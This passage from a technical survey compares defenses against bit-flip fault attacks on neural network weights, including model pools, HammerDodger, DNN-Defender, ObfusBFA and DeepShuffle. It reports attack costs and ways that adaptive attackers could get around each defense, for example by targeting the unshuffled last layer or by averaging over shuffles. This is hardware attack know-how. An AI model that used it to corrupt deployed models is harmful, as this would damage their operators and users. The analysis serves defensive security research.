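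Stopping early weakens this protection. If the system accepts two matching labels out of three, the attacker wins whenever at least two of the first three models are corrupted. With five of the 20 models corrupted, this happens in 160 of the 1,140 possible draws, or 14%. If all three have to agree, the attacker wins in fewer than 1% of draws, and when a draw mixes corrupted and intact models, the system collects more votes and may raise an alarm.

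Renewing the pool also removes flips, because the new weights overwrite the damaged ones or replace them elsewhere in memory. The attacker has to start again. But a pool used for 12 minutes leaves enough time for the flipping itself, which took DeepHammer less than ten minutes. The main obstacle would be recovering the new weights and searching them for bits to flip before the pool is replaced.

The base model is a more lasting target because every later pool derives from it, so a backdoor planted there might survive the noise and retraining. Morphence checks that each new model is nearly as accurate as the base model, but a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would pass this check. In Sardino, each ensemble exists for a fraction of a second, which is far too short for Rowhammer. But the generator stays in memory and determines every classifier, so an attacker would have to corrupt only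 that network.

### The memory cost of *k* models

A pool of *k* equally sized models takes *k* times the memory of one. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, so ten copies take 116 megabytes and 20 take 233. Running one randomly drawn model takes no more computation than having a single model, while a vote by all *k* models takes *k* times as much.

| Design | Models stored | Models run per input |
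|---|---|---|
| MTDeep, MNIST | 3 | 1 |
| MTDeep, ImageNet | 6 | 1 |
| Morphence | 10, plus the pools in waiting | 10 |
| Fork models, full vote | 20 | 20 |
| Fork models, stopping early | 20 | 3.1 to 8.4 on average |
| Sardino | 1 generator | as many as the frame rate allows |

Memory is not a serious problem for the small networks in these tests. Based on the layer sizes that Song and colleagues give, each road-sign network has at most about 2.4 million weights, so 20 of them would take less than 50 megabytes with 8-bit weights, and the Jetson AGX Xavier has 16 gigabytes. Memory is a much bigger problem for large models. Ten copies of a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need 70 gigabytes.

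A pool of models can take less space than early exits. Three separate ResNet-32s for CIFAR-10 would take 5.7 megabytes, while one with Aegis's exits takes 6.1. For the VGG-16, however, two extra networks would add about 117 megabytes, while the exits added 7.3. Flips in any one of three pooled models would affect at most a third of inferences. Aegis also saves about half of the computation, which a pool does not.

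A defender can save memory by having the models share a backbone, meaning the same early layers, and giving each its own later layers. This gives up the main advantage of a pool, because every inference passes through the backbone and one set of bit flips there harms all the models. Amich and Eshete describe another option, EI-MTD, which trains small student models for the device from a large model in the cloud. These students need less memory but remain separate.

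Early layers are often small, though, so duplicating them takes little memory. The first three layers of a VGG-16 contain about 112,000 weights, less than 1% of the network. Keeping ten versions of them would add only about a megabyte with 8-bit weights, and an attacker would need ten times as many bit flips to damage them on every path. The attacker would probably target the fourth layer instead, since it is the first one that all paths share. The defender would have to find out how many flips that layer can withstand before deciding where sharing should begin.

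## Moving the weights in memory: HammerDodger, DNN-Defender and ObfusBFA

A defender with room for only one model can keep moving that model's weights around in memory, so that the bit flips an attacker prepared hit the wrong weights. The model's answers stay the same, so it loses no accuracy and needs no retraining.

The defender assumes a bit flip that misses its target does as little harm as a random one. This is roughly true of quantized image classifiers, but not of every kind of model.

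### Shuffling channels

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest software version. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters over its input, and each filter produces one output channel, a grid of numbers that the next layer reads. Reordering the filters reorders the channels, but the network computes the same result as long as the next layer's weights for those channels are reordered to match.

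Suppose a layer has three input channels and four output channels, C1 to C4, and the next layer reads those four. At one pixel the channels have the values 2, 0, 5 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 3, −1, 2 and 4 and adds up the products. HammerDodger then swaps C1 and C4 in both layers.

| Position in memory | Before: channel, value × next weight | After: channel, value × next weight |
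|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1, 2 × 3 | C4, 1 × 4 |
| 2 | C2, 0 × −1 | C2, 0 × −1 |
| 3 | C3, 5 × 2 | C3, 5 × 2 |
| 4 | C4, 1 × 4 | C1, 2 × 3 |

The sum is 20 in both orders. If each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels of three input channels, it has 27 one-byte weights, and C4's filter originally fills bytes 81 to 107 of the layer. Reordering moves C4's tenth weight from byte 90 to byte 9, so an attacker who planned to flip its top bit at byte 90 now changes C1's tenth weight instead.

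Four channels have 24 possible orders, and C4 keeps its place in six of them. Real layers have more channels, and HammerDodger shuffles both the inputs and the outputs of every hidden layer, so a weight keeps its place only if its input and output channels both keep theirs. In a layer with 16 channels on each side, this happens in one shuffle out of 256.

Residual blocks and batch normalization need extra rules. In a residual block, a shortcut adds one layer's output to a later layer's output, channel by channel. Both layers must use the same channel order, or the network would add C1 to C4. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel, stores four numbers per channel (a running mean, a running variance, a scale and a shift), and all four must move with their channel.

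Shuffling moves whole weights, so a misplaced flip stays in the same layer and hits the same bit position in a different weight. An attacker who aimed at a top bit still hits a top bit, whereas most random flips would not.

### One shuffle a second

Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker learns every bit's new location as soon as a shuffle ends. The attacker must still get the right page of the model onto a suitable weak cell, a step called memory massaging. Gongye and colleagues cite DeepHammer's estimate that flipping bits in one target row takes dozens of seconds, and conclude that one shuffle per second is enough. The margin is probably smaller than this estimate suggests, because Yao and colleagues flipped about one bit every five seconds in one run.

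The model is vulnerable while it loads, because an attacker could prepare the memory in advance and wait for the weights to be written in their usual order. HammerDodger's loader therefore reads the file piece by piece and writes the weights into memory already shuffled.

Gongye and colleagues also argue that a defense only has to withstand about a dozen flips, because Rowhammer rarely produces more than one chosen flip in a 4-kilobyte page. At one flip per page, a ResNet-20, which fills 68 pages, could take at most 68 flips. The backdoor attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) also never plans more flips than the model has pages. Wang and colleagues, however, got around this limit in their physical attack.

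### The check with 20 images

Some shuffles happen to move a vulnerable weight to a place where the attacker flips a bit. In the tests, average accuracy stayed high with shuffling alone, but the gap between the best and worst shuffles was large. Shuffling also does not repair damaged weights, which move with their channels.

HammerDodger therefore monitors the network's outputs. Before deployment, the defender picks 20 images at random and stores the clean network's logits (its raw scores for each class) for them. After every batch of inputs, the program runs one of the 20 images and measures the distance between its new and stored logits, as the average absolute change per class. If the average of the 20 most recent distances exceeds a threshold, the program reloads the model from disk. The defender sets the threshold using a precomputed table that relates this distance to the loss of accuracy.

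The monitor can be slow to react. The overhead tests used batches of 128 images, and at the measured speeds a ResNet-18 takes about 1.5 seconds per batch, so a full round of 20 checks takes about half a minute. A ResNet-20 finishes a round in about one second. Severe damage may push the average over the threshold sooner.

### What the tests found

Gongye and colleagues used the 2019 search to find 20 sets of flips for each network, each large enough to reduce the intact model to guessing. They applied these flips to 4,000 randomly shuffled versions of the network. They simulated the flips and allowed several in one page, which favors the attacker. With a reload threshold below 6, all three networks kept their original accuracy or lost very little.

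The overhead was small on a workstation processor.

| Network and dataset | One shuffle | One check | One reload | Images per second, no defense | Images per second, HammerDodger without reloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.44 ms | 0.42 ms | 25.71 ms | 2,370 | 2,351 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4.71 ms | 0.61 ms | 37.3 ms | 1,641 | 1,628 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14.36 ms | 1.63 ms | 209.71 ms | 86.3 | 85.1 |

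The defense slows the two small networks by 0.8% and the ResNet-18 by 1.4% when nobody attacks. Reloads slow them more. Gongye and colleagues report a throughput loss of less than 10% for the ResNet-18 and a larger loss for the small networks, whose reloads are long compared with their inference time. By the table's figures, an attacker who forced a reload after every batch could cut the throughput of a ResNet-20 or ResNet-32 by about a third without lowering its accuracy.

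On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, one to three flips caused reloads so often that additional flips hardly reduced throughput further. A good part of the protection on these two datasets therefore seems to come from the monitor. Gongye and colleagues did not report a test of the monitor without shuffling, which would have shown how much the shuffling adds.

### Attackers that HammerDodger has not faced

In these tests, the attacker chose every flip set for the original order. The threat model allows a much stronger attacker, who can read the victim's memory and so learn the new order. Gongye and colleagues answer that attacker only with the argument about massaging time.

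That argument assumes that every shuffle forces the attacker to massage memory again. If the shuffled weights stay on the same physical pages, massaging once may be enough. The weak cells do not move, so an attacker who can read the order only has to wait until a valuable weight lands on one of them. Hammering then takes much less than a second, because a flip has to happen between two refreshes, typically 64 milliseconds apart. In a layer with 16 channels on each side, a given weight returns to a given cell once in 256 shuffles on average, or about every four minutes. With 512 channels on each side, the wait would be about three days. Shuffling may therefore protect the wide layers of a large network far better than the narrow layers of a small one.

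Newer attacks also need less preparation. The 2025 paper *Half Spectre, Full Exploit* describes a Rowhammer exploit that works without massaging and uses a side channel to locate the victim's data in physical memory. The exploit corrupts the operating system's page tables, so it isn't evidence that weights are equally easy to hit, but it weakens the assumption that an attacker always needs dozens of seconds.

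Another gap is that HammerDodger never shuffles the first layer's inputs, usually the three color channels of an image, or the last layer's outputs, one per class. In a ResNet-20, a first-layer weight therefore returns to its old place in one shuffle out of 16, and a few bit flips do the most damage in that layer.

The last layer may be a bigger problem for the defender. All the weights that feed one class's score stay in the same row, whatever the order of the inputs. TBT should still fail, because it needs particular weights in that row to match its trigger. But an attacker who only wants to push all images toward one class can use any weight in the row. Most weak memory cells flip in only one direction, and a cell that flips a weight's top bit from 1 to 0 always raises the stored weight by 128 steps. A ResNet's last layer receives averages of values that are never negative, so raising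 any weight in the row raises the class's score or leaves it unchanged. The last layer's bias terms also stay in place, and Abumandour found that a few flips in high-precision bias terms can ruin a quantized network. Gongye and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

The monitor should detect an attack that pushes all images toward one class. It would have more trouble with a backdoor, since its 20 reference images carry no trigger. The reload could also fail to restore a clean model, because operating systems usually keep recently read files in memory, in their original order, and serve later reads from that copy. An attacker who flips bits in that copy would corrupt every reload until the system reads the file from disk again.

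### Swapping rows inside the memory chip

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) moves the weights in hardware. Its designers include Adnan Rakin, first author of the 2019 attack. To flip a bit, the attacker has to access a neighboring row enough times before the next refresh, about 4,800 in a recent type of low-power memory. Any read of the victim row restores its charge, so copying the row elsewhere cancels all the hammering so far.

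Earlier hardware defenses, Randomized Row-Swap and its successor Secure Row-Swap, move the row that the attacker is hammering. An attacker who knows where the weights are can simply start on whichever row now lies next to them. DNN-Defender moves the row that holds the weights. A command sequence called RowClone copies a whole row inside the chip in under 100 nanoseconds, without sending the data to the processor, and each swap has four steps:

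1. Copy a randomly chosen row to a spare row.
2. Copy the target row, which holds the weights to protect, to the random row's place.
3. Copy the random row's data from the spare row to the target's old place.
4. Copy a less important row to the spare row, which refreshes it as well.

The row copied into the spare row can serve as the random row of the next swap, so each later swap needs only three copies. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can track the target row when it moves. The attacker then has to start hammering again from zero, and the next swap comes before the count is high enough to flip a bit. So DNN-Defender does not depend on keeping the new location secret, as long as it swaps rows fast enough.

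The defender chooses which rows to protect by repeating the 2019 search for the most damaging bits, as Yao and colleagues did. Protecting the few bits they listed helped little, but Zhou and colleagues list thousands.

Without a defense, 20 bit flips lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 91.71% to 10.90%. With DNN-Defender, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. That result is little evidence on its own, because the defender had protected the same number of vulnerable bits and the swaps keep protected bits from flipping. SHADOW, another design that shuffles rows inside the chip, kept 88.80% accuracy after 985 flips.

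The more useful test is against an informed attacker, who first tries all the protected bits without success and then looks for others. On a VGG-11, this attacker needed about six times as many extra flips when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the extra flips did no more harm than random ones.

Zhou and colleagues say that 24,000 bits are about 4% of the model, but a VGG-11's convolutional layers alone have 9.2 million weights, so the share is closer to 0.03%. A count of rows would be more useful. A DRAM row usually holds 8 kilobytes, so those layers fit in about 1,100 rows. The protected bits are probably spread over most of them, in which case the chip would be moving nearly the whole model.

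The number of bits that DNN-Defender can protect depends on the memory's RowHammer threshold. It can protect up to about 55,000 bits at a threshold of 8,000 accesses, but only about 7,000 at a threshold of 1,000, because the attacker needs less time to flip a bit. These limits assume that every protected bit is in a row of its own. Thresholds have been falling with each generation of chips.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break DNN-Defender at a threshold of 4,000, compared with 894 for SHADOW. The design adds 0.02% to the chip's area. These figures come from circuit and system simulations. An operator could not install the defense on existing machines, because the memory controller has to issue new commands.

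### Padding the network

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025; published at HOST 2026) leaves the weights in their usual order and inserts padding between them. It also protects compiled programs by adding instructions that do nothing, but only the weight padding is comparable to shuffling.

The defender first ranks the weights by how strongly the network's error responds to them and lists the addresses of the most critical ones. The program then inserts two kinds of padding:

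- A dummy neuron, or a dummy filter in a convolutional layer, has only zeros as weights and a bias of zero. The next layer gets an extra input, also with zero weights.
- A dummy layer passes its input on unchanged. In a convolutional network it is a set of 1 × 1 filters, each of which copies one channel.

A dense layer with three inputs and four neurons has 12 weights. Adding a dummy neuron at the front inserts three zeros, which shift every real weight three bytes later in memory. A bit flip that the attacker planned for the eighth weight then hits the fifth.

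The program always inserts padding before critical weights and inserts it elsewhere with a set probability. Yan and colleagues consider probabilities below 0.3 sufficient. The program then searches the padded network for critical weights again. If one now lies at an address on the old list, the program discards the pattern and draws another. HammerDodger does not have this check. Generating a valid pattern took about 0.2 seconds on average.

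The program draws a new pattern each time it loads the model, and Yan and colleagues suggest also refreshing it periodically, for example every 10 minutes. All inputs in between use the same layout. They consider this safe because flipping bits with Rowhammer takes "multiple hours", but DeepHammer's flips took less than ten minutes. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* describes Phoenix, a 2025 attack that takes full control of a computer with current DDR5 memory in under two minutes. Phoenix has a different target, but its speed suggests 10 minutes is a long time to leave a layout in place.

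The attacker would also have to discover the layout within that time. Yan and colleagues argue that side channels are too coarse for this. When they repeated an earlier side-channel attack for extracting models, it recovered the layout with only 0.7% accuracy. But an attacker may not need every detail. Zhou and colleagues, among others, consider it practical to learn the widths of a network's layers through side channels. From the widths of the padded layers, an attacker could tell how many dummy neurons each one has, though not where they are.

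### Larger flip budgets against ObfusBFA

Yan and colleagues tested the 2019 untargeted attack with ordinary and larger budgets, again in simulation. The table gives the accuracy after the attack. The VGG-16 classifies German traffic signs.

| Network and dataset | Flips | Before the attack | After, no defense | After, ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 85.36% | 11.46% | 82.53% |
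| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 113 | 85.36% | 10.54% | 80.32% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 75.84% | 0.10% | 75.85% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 156 | 75.84% | 0.10% | 69.45% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 30 | 84.26% | 18.14% | 84.39% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 149 | 84.26% | 6.69% | 80.11% |

The defense worked well, but the misplaced flips still did some harm. The ResNet-50 lost 6.4 points after 156 of them, while Rakin and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 lost only 0.6 after 100 random flips. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Padding by whole weights would explain part of the gap because, like shuffling, it turns a flip aimed at one weight's top bit into a flip of another weight's top bit.

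Larger budgets barely helped targeted attacks. T-BFA, which makes a network mistake one class for another, succeeded on 8.16%, 0.11% and 1.81% of images against the protected ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with 6 to 20 flips, and on 8.22%, 0.11% and 1.90% with 146 to 162. TBT succeeded on at most 8.11% of images with about 100 to 150 flips, and TA-LBF on at most 2.7%. OneFlip, which uses a single flip, failed completely. This makes sense because a targeted attack depends on a few exact weights, and the padding moves all of them.

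These attackers did not take the padding into account. For the adaptive test, Yan and colleagues let the attacker flip every bit within a distance *x* of each planned address, with *x* between 3 and 11. The protected ResNet-20's accuracy was lowest at *x* = 3, where it fell to 76.11%. Wider ranges did less damage, and accuracy stayed at 82.14% from *x* = 7 on, which is odd because the attacker flips more bits as *x* grows. T-BFA's success rate against a ResNet-34 rose from 10.43% to 22.9%, but it was 22.9% at all five distances.

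The search range is also much too narrow for this defense. In a convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 3 × 3 filters, one dummy filter has 576 weights and pushes everything behind it back by 576 positions, so a search of 11 positions on either side cannot reach the moved weights. An attacker who knows the design would try displacements of 576, 1,152 and so on, and the padding of earlier layers would add further steps of known sizes. There may be too many combinations to cover with a realistic budget, but nobody has counted them. The failure of one weak attack cannot establish the "strong empirical upper bound on potential risks" that Yan and colleagues claim for their adaptive tests, because a better attack might succeed.

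ObfusBFA's overhead is higher than HammerDodger's. In the tests with large budgets, inference took 5.2% to 7.3% longer, and the slowdown grows with the amount of padding. In return, the layout changes far less often. HammerDodger reorders the weights about 600 times in the ten minutes that ObfusBFA would keep one pattern.

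## DeepShuffle: reordering weight transfers on a shared FPGA

HammerDodger, DNN-Defender and ObfusBFA protect weights stored in memory. A weight can also change on its way from memory to the processor while the stored copy stays correct. Researchers have demonstrated this on FPGAs that run circuits from several cloud customers at the same time.

DeepShuffle defends against Deep-Dup, an attack of this kind. Like HammerDodger, it reorders a network's channels, but it draws a new order for every inference. It is mainly meant to confuse an attacker who does not know the model and learns by trial and error.

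### Faults on the way to the chip

Customers who share an FPGA get separate regions of it, but all regions use the same power supply. For *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) built a prototype with a victim's neural network in one region and an attacker's circuit in another. The victim's weights do not fit in the chip's own memory, so the accelerator copies them from external DRAM one layer at a time, in a steady stream of small packages.

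The attacker's circuit suddenly draws a lot of power, which briefly lowers the voltage across the chip and slows the signals. The receiving side may then read one package twice and miss the next, so a copy of one weight replaces its neighbor. The wrong value stays on the chip until the network finishes that layer. The next inference reloads the weights from the intact copy in DRAM, so the attacker has to repeat every fault in every inference. The number of faults per inference is therefore the counterpart of the flip budget.

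The threat depends on customers using the same FPGA at the same time, which was still a proposal when this research began. Zeitouni's *Secure FPGA Multi-Tenancy in the Cloud* noted that commercial providers let customers use an FPGA one after another, and *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) attributes simultaneous use to academic work. The Deep-Dup paper also acknowledged that cloud providers did not yet offer simultaneous use.

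Research on such attacks has continued nonetheless. *DeepStrike* (2021) describes an attack that disturbs a network's computation instead of its weights. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) built a power-wasting circuit that is also a working neural network. It passed the design checks meant to catch malicious circuits, and they used it to cause faults in a neighboring encryption circuit.

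### A search that needs no copy of the model

In the Deep-Dup tests, 100 random faults lowered the accuracy of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 only from 90.23% to 90.04%. An attacker who cannot see the weights therefore has to find the few sensitive transfers by experiment.

Deep-Dup does this with an evolutionary search that adds one fault per round. The attacker picks a few random positions in the stream of weights, causes a fault at each in turn, and measures how wrong the network's answers become on some sample images. The search then makes four variants of each position by combining it with others, tests them the same way, and keeps the most harmful. At the end of the round, the attacker adds the most harmful position to the list of faults to repeat in every inference, and the next round builds on that list.

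For this, the attacker needs sample images, the network's output scores, and a sensor on the chip that reveals when weights are moving, but not the network's gradients, weights or architecture. Without access to the model, Rakin and colleagues made a ResNet-50 misclassify every ostrich image in ImageNet with 26 faults. With a copy of the model to experiment on, they reduced the VGG-11 to random guessing with 77 faults and a MobileNetV2, a compact network for small devices, with one.

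The price is a very large number of inferences. Each round tests every candidate's four variants on all the sample images, so

inferences = candidates × 4 × rounds × images.

With 5 candidates and 128 images, a search that takes 241 rounds needs 616,960 inferences. They are all useful only if the transfer at a given position, such as 300, carries the same weight in every trial and again when the attacker uses the fault.

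### A new order for every inference

The attack's designers had already tried to break this repetition. When they sent the weights of a ResNet-20 in a different but fixed order, the attack needed 26 faults instead of 28, because the search adapted to the new positions. When they drew a new random order for every transmission, accuracy was still 53.3% after 180 faults. They doubted this was practical, since the chip would also have to receive the order information, and they cited work in which random shuffling used up to nine times as much energy.

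DeepShuffle, which the same four researchers presented in 2024, avoids that overhead by reordering whole channels. The next layer reads them in the matching order, so the chip needs no extra information. The weights stay in place in DRAM, and the program changes only the order of the pointers that tell the accelerator which channel to fetch next.

*DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues) illustrates the effect of shuffling with a picture of a wolf and the second convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which has 64 input channels. A fault timed to hit one channel's weights badly distorted the layer's output. After a shuffle, the same fault at the same moment hit a different channel's weights. If that channel carries little information about the picture, the fault has almost no effect.

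Shuffling disrupts the search in a similar way. In one illustration, the four variants of a candidate produce errors of 1.69, 1.78, 1.96 and 1.63, so the search keeps the third, which has the highest error. If the transfer order changes between measurements, that error may be highest only because an important channel happened to be in transit at that moment. The search then keeps a position that did damage by chance, and the weight it hit has moved by the next inference. Faults kept from earlier rounds also hit different weights each time, which adds noise to every later measurement.

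DeepShuffle, like HammerDodger, does not reorder the first layer's input channels or the last layer's outputs. This gap matters less here because the accelerator in these tests runs both layers on an ordinary processor next to the FPGA fabric, so their weights do not pass through the transfers that Deep-Dup attacks.

### Results on the VTA accelerator

Luo and colleagues tested the defense on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source design, with 8-bit weights and a new transfer order for every inference. They stopped each search after 1,000 rounds or once it had ruined the network. The speech network recognizes 35 spoken words, so random guessing would be about 3% accurate.

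| Network and data | Accuracy before the attack | After the attack, no defense | After the attack, DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 11.98% (241 rounds) | 72.8% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 11.8% (68 rounds) | 11.8% (456 rounds) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.22% (213 rounds) | 6.84% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.78% | 0.52% (374 rounds) | 60.7% (1,000 rounds) |
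| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.13% | 0.13% (2 rounds) | 1.88% (20 rounds) |
| M5, speech commands | 84.0% | 3.0% (49 rounds) | 3.0% (351 rounds) |

DeepShuffle made the attack harder in all six cases, but only the VGG-11 and the ResNet-50 kept most of their accuracy. The ResNet-20, the MobileNetV2 and the speech network still ended at or near the accuracy of random guessing, after roughly seven to ten times as many rounds. Luo and colleagues count the ResNet-18 as successfully defended because the attack did not reduce its accuracy as far as it reduced the unprotected model's, but at 6.84% it had lost nine-tenths of its accuracy. In a separate run of 20 repeated attacks on this network, accuracy averaged about 35% after 400 rounds, so the damage builds up slowly and does not level off there.

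Compact networks fared worst, probably because each of their weights matters more. Luo and colleagues attacked the ResNet-20 one layer at a time. With DeepShuffle, the network kept at least 60% accuracy after 400 rounds when they attacked the large layers near the end, but it lost much more accuracy when they attacked the small early layers.

Another attack targeted the ships in CIFAR-10. The attacker wants ships misclassified but does not choose the wrong label, so "targeted" has a looser meaning here than in the Aegis tests. Without a defense, the VGG-11 recognized 1.80% of ships after 434 rounds. With DeepShuffle, it recognized 95.00% after 1,000 rounds, slightly more than the 93.2% before the attack. The ResNet-20 recognized 69.75% with DeepShuffle and 1.88% without a defense.

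The paper's headline claim, based on these results, is that after 2.3 times the attacker's effort, the protected VGG-11 is about 60% more accurate under an untargeted attack and 93% more accurate under a targeted one. Both figures are percentage-point differences. The effort ratio of 2.3 fits only the targeted attack (1,000 rounds against 434). The untargeted attacker made 4.1 times as many rounds, so the claim understates how well the defense did there. The 93 points refer only to ships. Over all ten classes, the gain under the targeted attack was 37 points, from 51.63% to 88.58%.

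DeepShuffle increased inference time by 2.4% to 2.8% on four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. Most of the extra time goes to generating the new orders, which took 12.1 milliseconds for a ResNet-18 and 33.6 for a ResNet-50. The percentages are low partly because inference on this setup is slow, taking 1.3 seconds per image for the ResNet-50. If an accelerator took 100 milliseconds per image, the same 33.6 milliseconds would add about a third. Luo and colleagues leave faster accelerators to future work.

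### An attacker who knows about the shuffling

The paper's adaptive attacker knows that the network shuffles its channels but has no access to its weights. Luo and colleagues let this attacker test more candidates in each round and run as many rounds as necessary. They consider a larger search the only way around the randomness. The table gives the effort needed to reduce the network to about 11% to 12% accuracy. The network is apparently ResNet-20, since the first row repeats the earlier ResNet-20 result.

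| Candidates per round | Rounds, no defense | Rounds, DeepShuffle | Inferences, no defense | Inferences, DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 456 | 174,080 | 1,167,360 |
| 20 | 16 | 193 | 163,840 | 1,976,320 |
| 100 | 11 | 112 | 563,200 | 5,734,400 |
| 500 | 7 | 106 | 1,792,000 | 27,136,000 |

A larger search needs fewer rounds, so it needs fewer faults per inference, but it takes more inferences in total. DeepShuffle multiplied the number of inferences by 6.7 to 15 but did not stop the attack in any of the four rows.

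Whether this slowdown is enough depends on how long the attacker can keep going. A ResNet-18 inference takes half a second on this accelerator, so the search took the equivalent of about a day and a half without a defense and more than a week with DeepShuffle. A service might notice more than a million queries from one customer. Luo and colleagues also argue that longer attacks are easier to detect, although in the Deep-Dup paper they had called detecting the faults from the chip's power use extremely difficult, if not impossible.

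In their summary, printed with the paper, the reviewers raise the same doubt about attackers who increase their effort, and question whether the results carry over to larger networks and other attacks. Luo and colleagues accept the point about effort and reply that a moving-target defense aims to make attacks less likely to succeed.

DeepShuffle does not test an attacker who measures each candidate under many orders and averages the results. Each score comes from 128 images and the order changes at every inference, but "inference" seems to mean one pass over all 128 images, so each score would reflect a single order. Another experiment supports this reading. With 20 candidates, the attack needed 193 rounds when the order changed at every inference, 93 when it changed at every second one and 73 at every fifth. If each image had its own order, changing the order less often would make the average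 noisier and the attack harder. With one order per pass, less frequent changes let successive candidates share an order, so the search can compare them fairly.

An attacker could recover part of the signal by averaging over enough shuffled orders, because DeepShuffle moves weights only within their layer. The layers still load one after another, so a transfer at a given moment always carries some weight from the same layer. Averaging would therefore reveal which layers are most sensitive, though not which weights. This may explain how the search worked against random orders in the Deep-Dup paper, where it reduced the ResNet-20 to 53.3% accuracy with 180 faults, while 180 blind faults left it at 87.9%. Rakin and colleagues warned at the time that an attacker with many queries could estimate the distribution of the randomness.

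Ten measurements per candidate would take ten times as many inferences, unless better scores shortened the search. An attacker with a copy of the weights would not need these measurements, because they could mount an expected-loss attack by simulating thousands of orders on their own machine. The version of Deep-Dup that uses a copy of the model already accounts for the chance that a power surge fails to cause a fault. With a success rate of 40% instead of 80%, it needed about twice as many faults against the VGG-11.

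Luo and colleagues say their adaptive test covers a white-box attacker. That term usually means an attacker who knows the weights, and they don't test one. Their main measure of the attacker's effort, the number of queries, would also be a poor one for such an attacker, who could do nearly all the work offline.

### Permuting the last layer

A similar defense against a different attack helps show what reordering can and cannot do. *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation* (Ordoñez and Yang, 2024) defends against an attack that briefly disturbs the accelerator's clock while it computes the final layer. The accelerator computes the class scores in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the disturbance determines which classes get a wrong, often very high, score. The attacker can therefore push an image toward a chosen range of classes without knowing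 the model.

The defense computes the groups of classes in a different order, with a random starting point. On three ImageNet classifiers, this lowered the attack's success rate from 67–90% to 1.1–1.3%. That is about the rate expected by chance, since a group of 16 classes is 1.6% of the 1,000.

The disturbance still produces a wrong answer, but with a random label. Without score correction, a single disturbance lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.7% to 11.2%. Ordoñez and Yang therefore also recompute, at a random later time, any group with a suspiciously high score and keep whichever of the two values is closer to zero. This restored accuracy to 74.1% and added about 1.5% to the running time. The tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the permutation, for example by repeating the same query until the disturbance hits the right group.

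## Floating-point weights, compiled programs and language models

Nearly all the tests so far used image classifiers with 8-bit weights, running in an ordinary software framework. In that setting, but not everywhere, it is reasonable to assume that a bit flip that misses its target does little harm and that an attacker has to know the weights to pick a good target.

### One exponent bit

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its size, and 23 mantissa bits, which hold its digits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, which equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. The format adds 127 to the exponent, so the exponent bits hold 124, or 01111100. Flipping the top bit gives 11111100, or 252, so the exponent becomes 252 − 127 = 125 and the weight grows to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sixteenth mantissa bit would only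 change 0.15625 to 0.15625828.

Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers, one at a time. In most models, at least one weight had a bit whose flip removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. In a typical model, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip removed more than 10% of the accuracy. The share is close to half because the usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a huge positive weight does more harm than a huge negative one. With an activation function that lets negative values through, the share in a small MNIST network rose from 50% to 99%.

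They concluded that an attacker who shares a machine with the victim, and knows nothing about the model, can cause accuracy drops of up to 99% with a single bit flip. They also found two partial remedies. Storing the weights at low precision cut the share of vulnerable weights in an MNIST network from 50% to 1–2%, and capping the activations cut the share from 47% to 3% in AlexNet, a larger classifier.

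### Misplaced flips in floating-point weights

HammerDodger and ObfusBFA move whole weights, so a flip aimed at a top exponent bit lands on the top exponent bit of another weight. In five ImageNet classifiers, Hong and colleagues flipped only that bit in 20,000 sampled weights, and 41% to 49% of the flips reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. If 45% of misplaced flips do this much harm, the chance that at least one of five does is 95%. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 can flip that bit in almost every weight.

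Flips at completely random positions would do less harm, because only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit. Even so, a hundred random flips would have about a three-in-four chance of reducing the model's accuracy by a tenth or more. The same number barely affected Rakin and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet-18.

DNN-Defender refreshes the memory rows it protects before their bits can flip, so it doesn't rely on misplaced flips being harmless. But nearly every row of a floating-point model holds bits that are dangerous to flip. A ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights fills about 12,500 rows of 8 kilobytes, and DNN-Defender can protect only about 7,000 when a thousand accesses are enough to flip a bit.

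Random paths also lose much of their value. Flipping one exponent bit in the first layer may ruin a network with random exits, and ten flips may be enough to ruin a pool of ten separate models.

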